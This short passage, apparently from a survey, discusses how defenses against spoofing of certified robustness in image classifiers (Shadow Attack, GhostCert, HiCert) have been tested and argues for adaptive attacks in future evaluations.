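### Tests against spoofing

No published work appears to have tested the remedies proposed in 2025 or 2026 against the Shadow Attack or GhostCert. The HiCert experiments included real attacks, but only patch attacks. Vo and colleagues tested GhostCert on existing defenses and found the denoiser-based one the hardest to fool, although many attacks on it still succeeded.

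A useful test would let the attacker adapt to the remedy. If the system rejects radii outside a certain range, the attacker should aim for a radius inside it. If the system uses a detector, the attacker should also search for an image that the detector accepts. Tramèr notes that later tests completely broke many of the detectors whose claims had implied implausibly robust classifiers.
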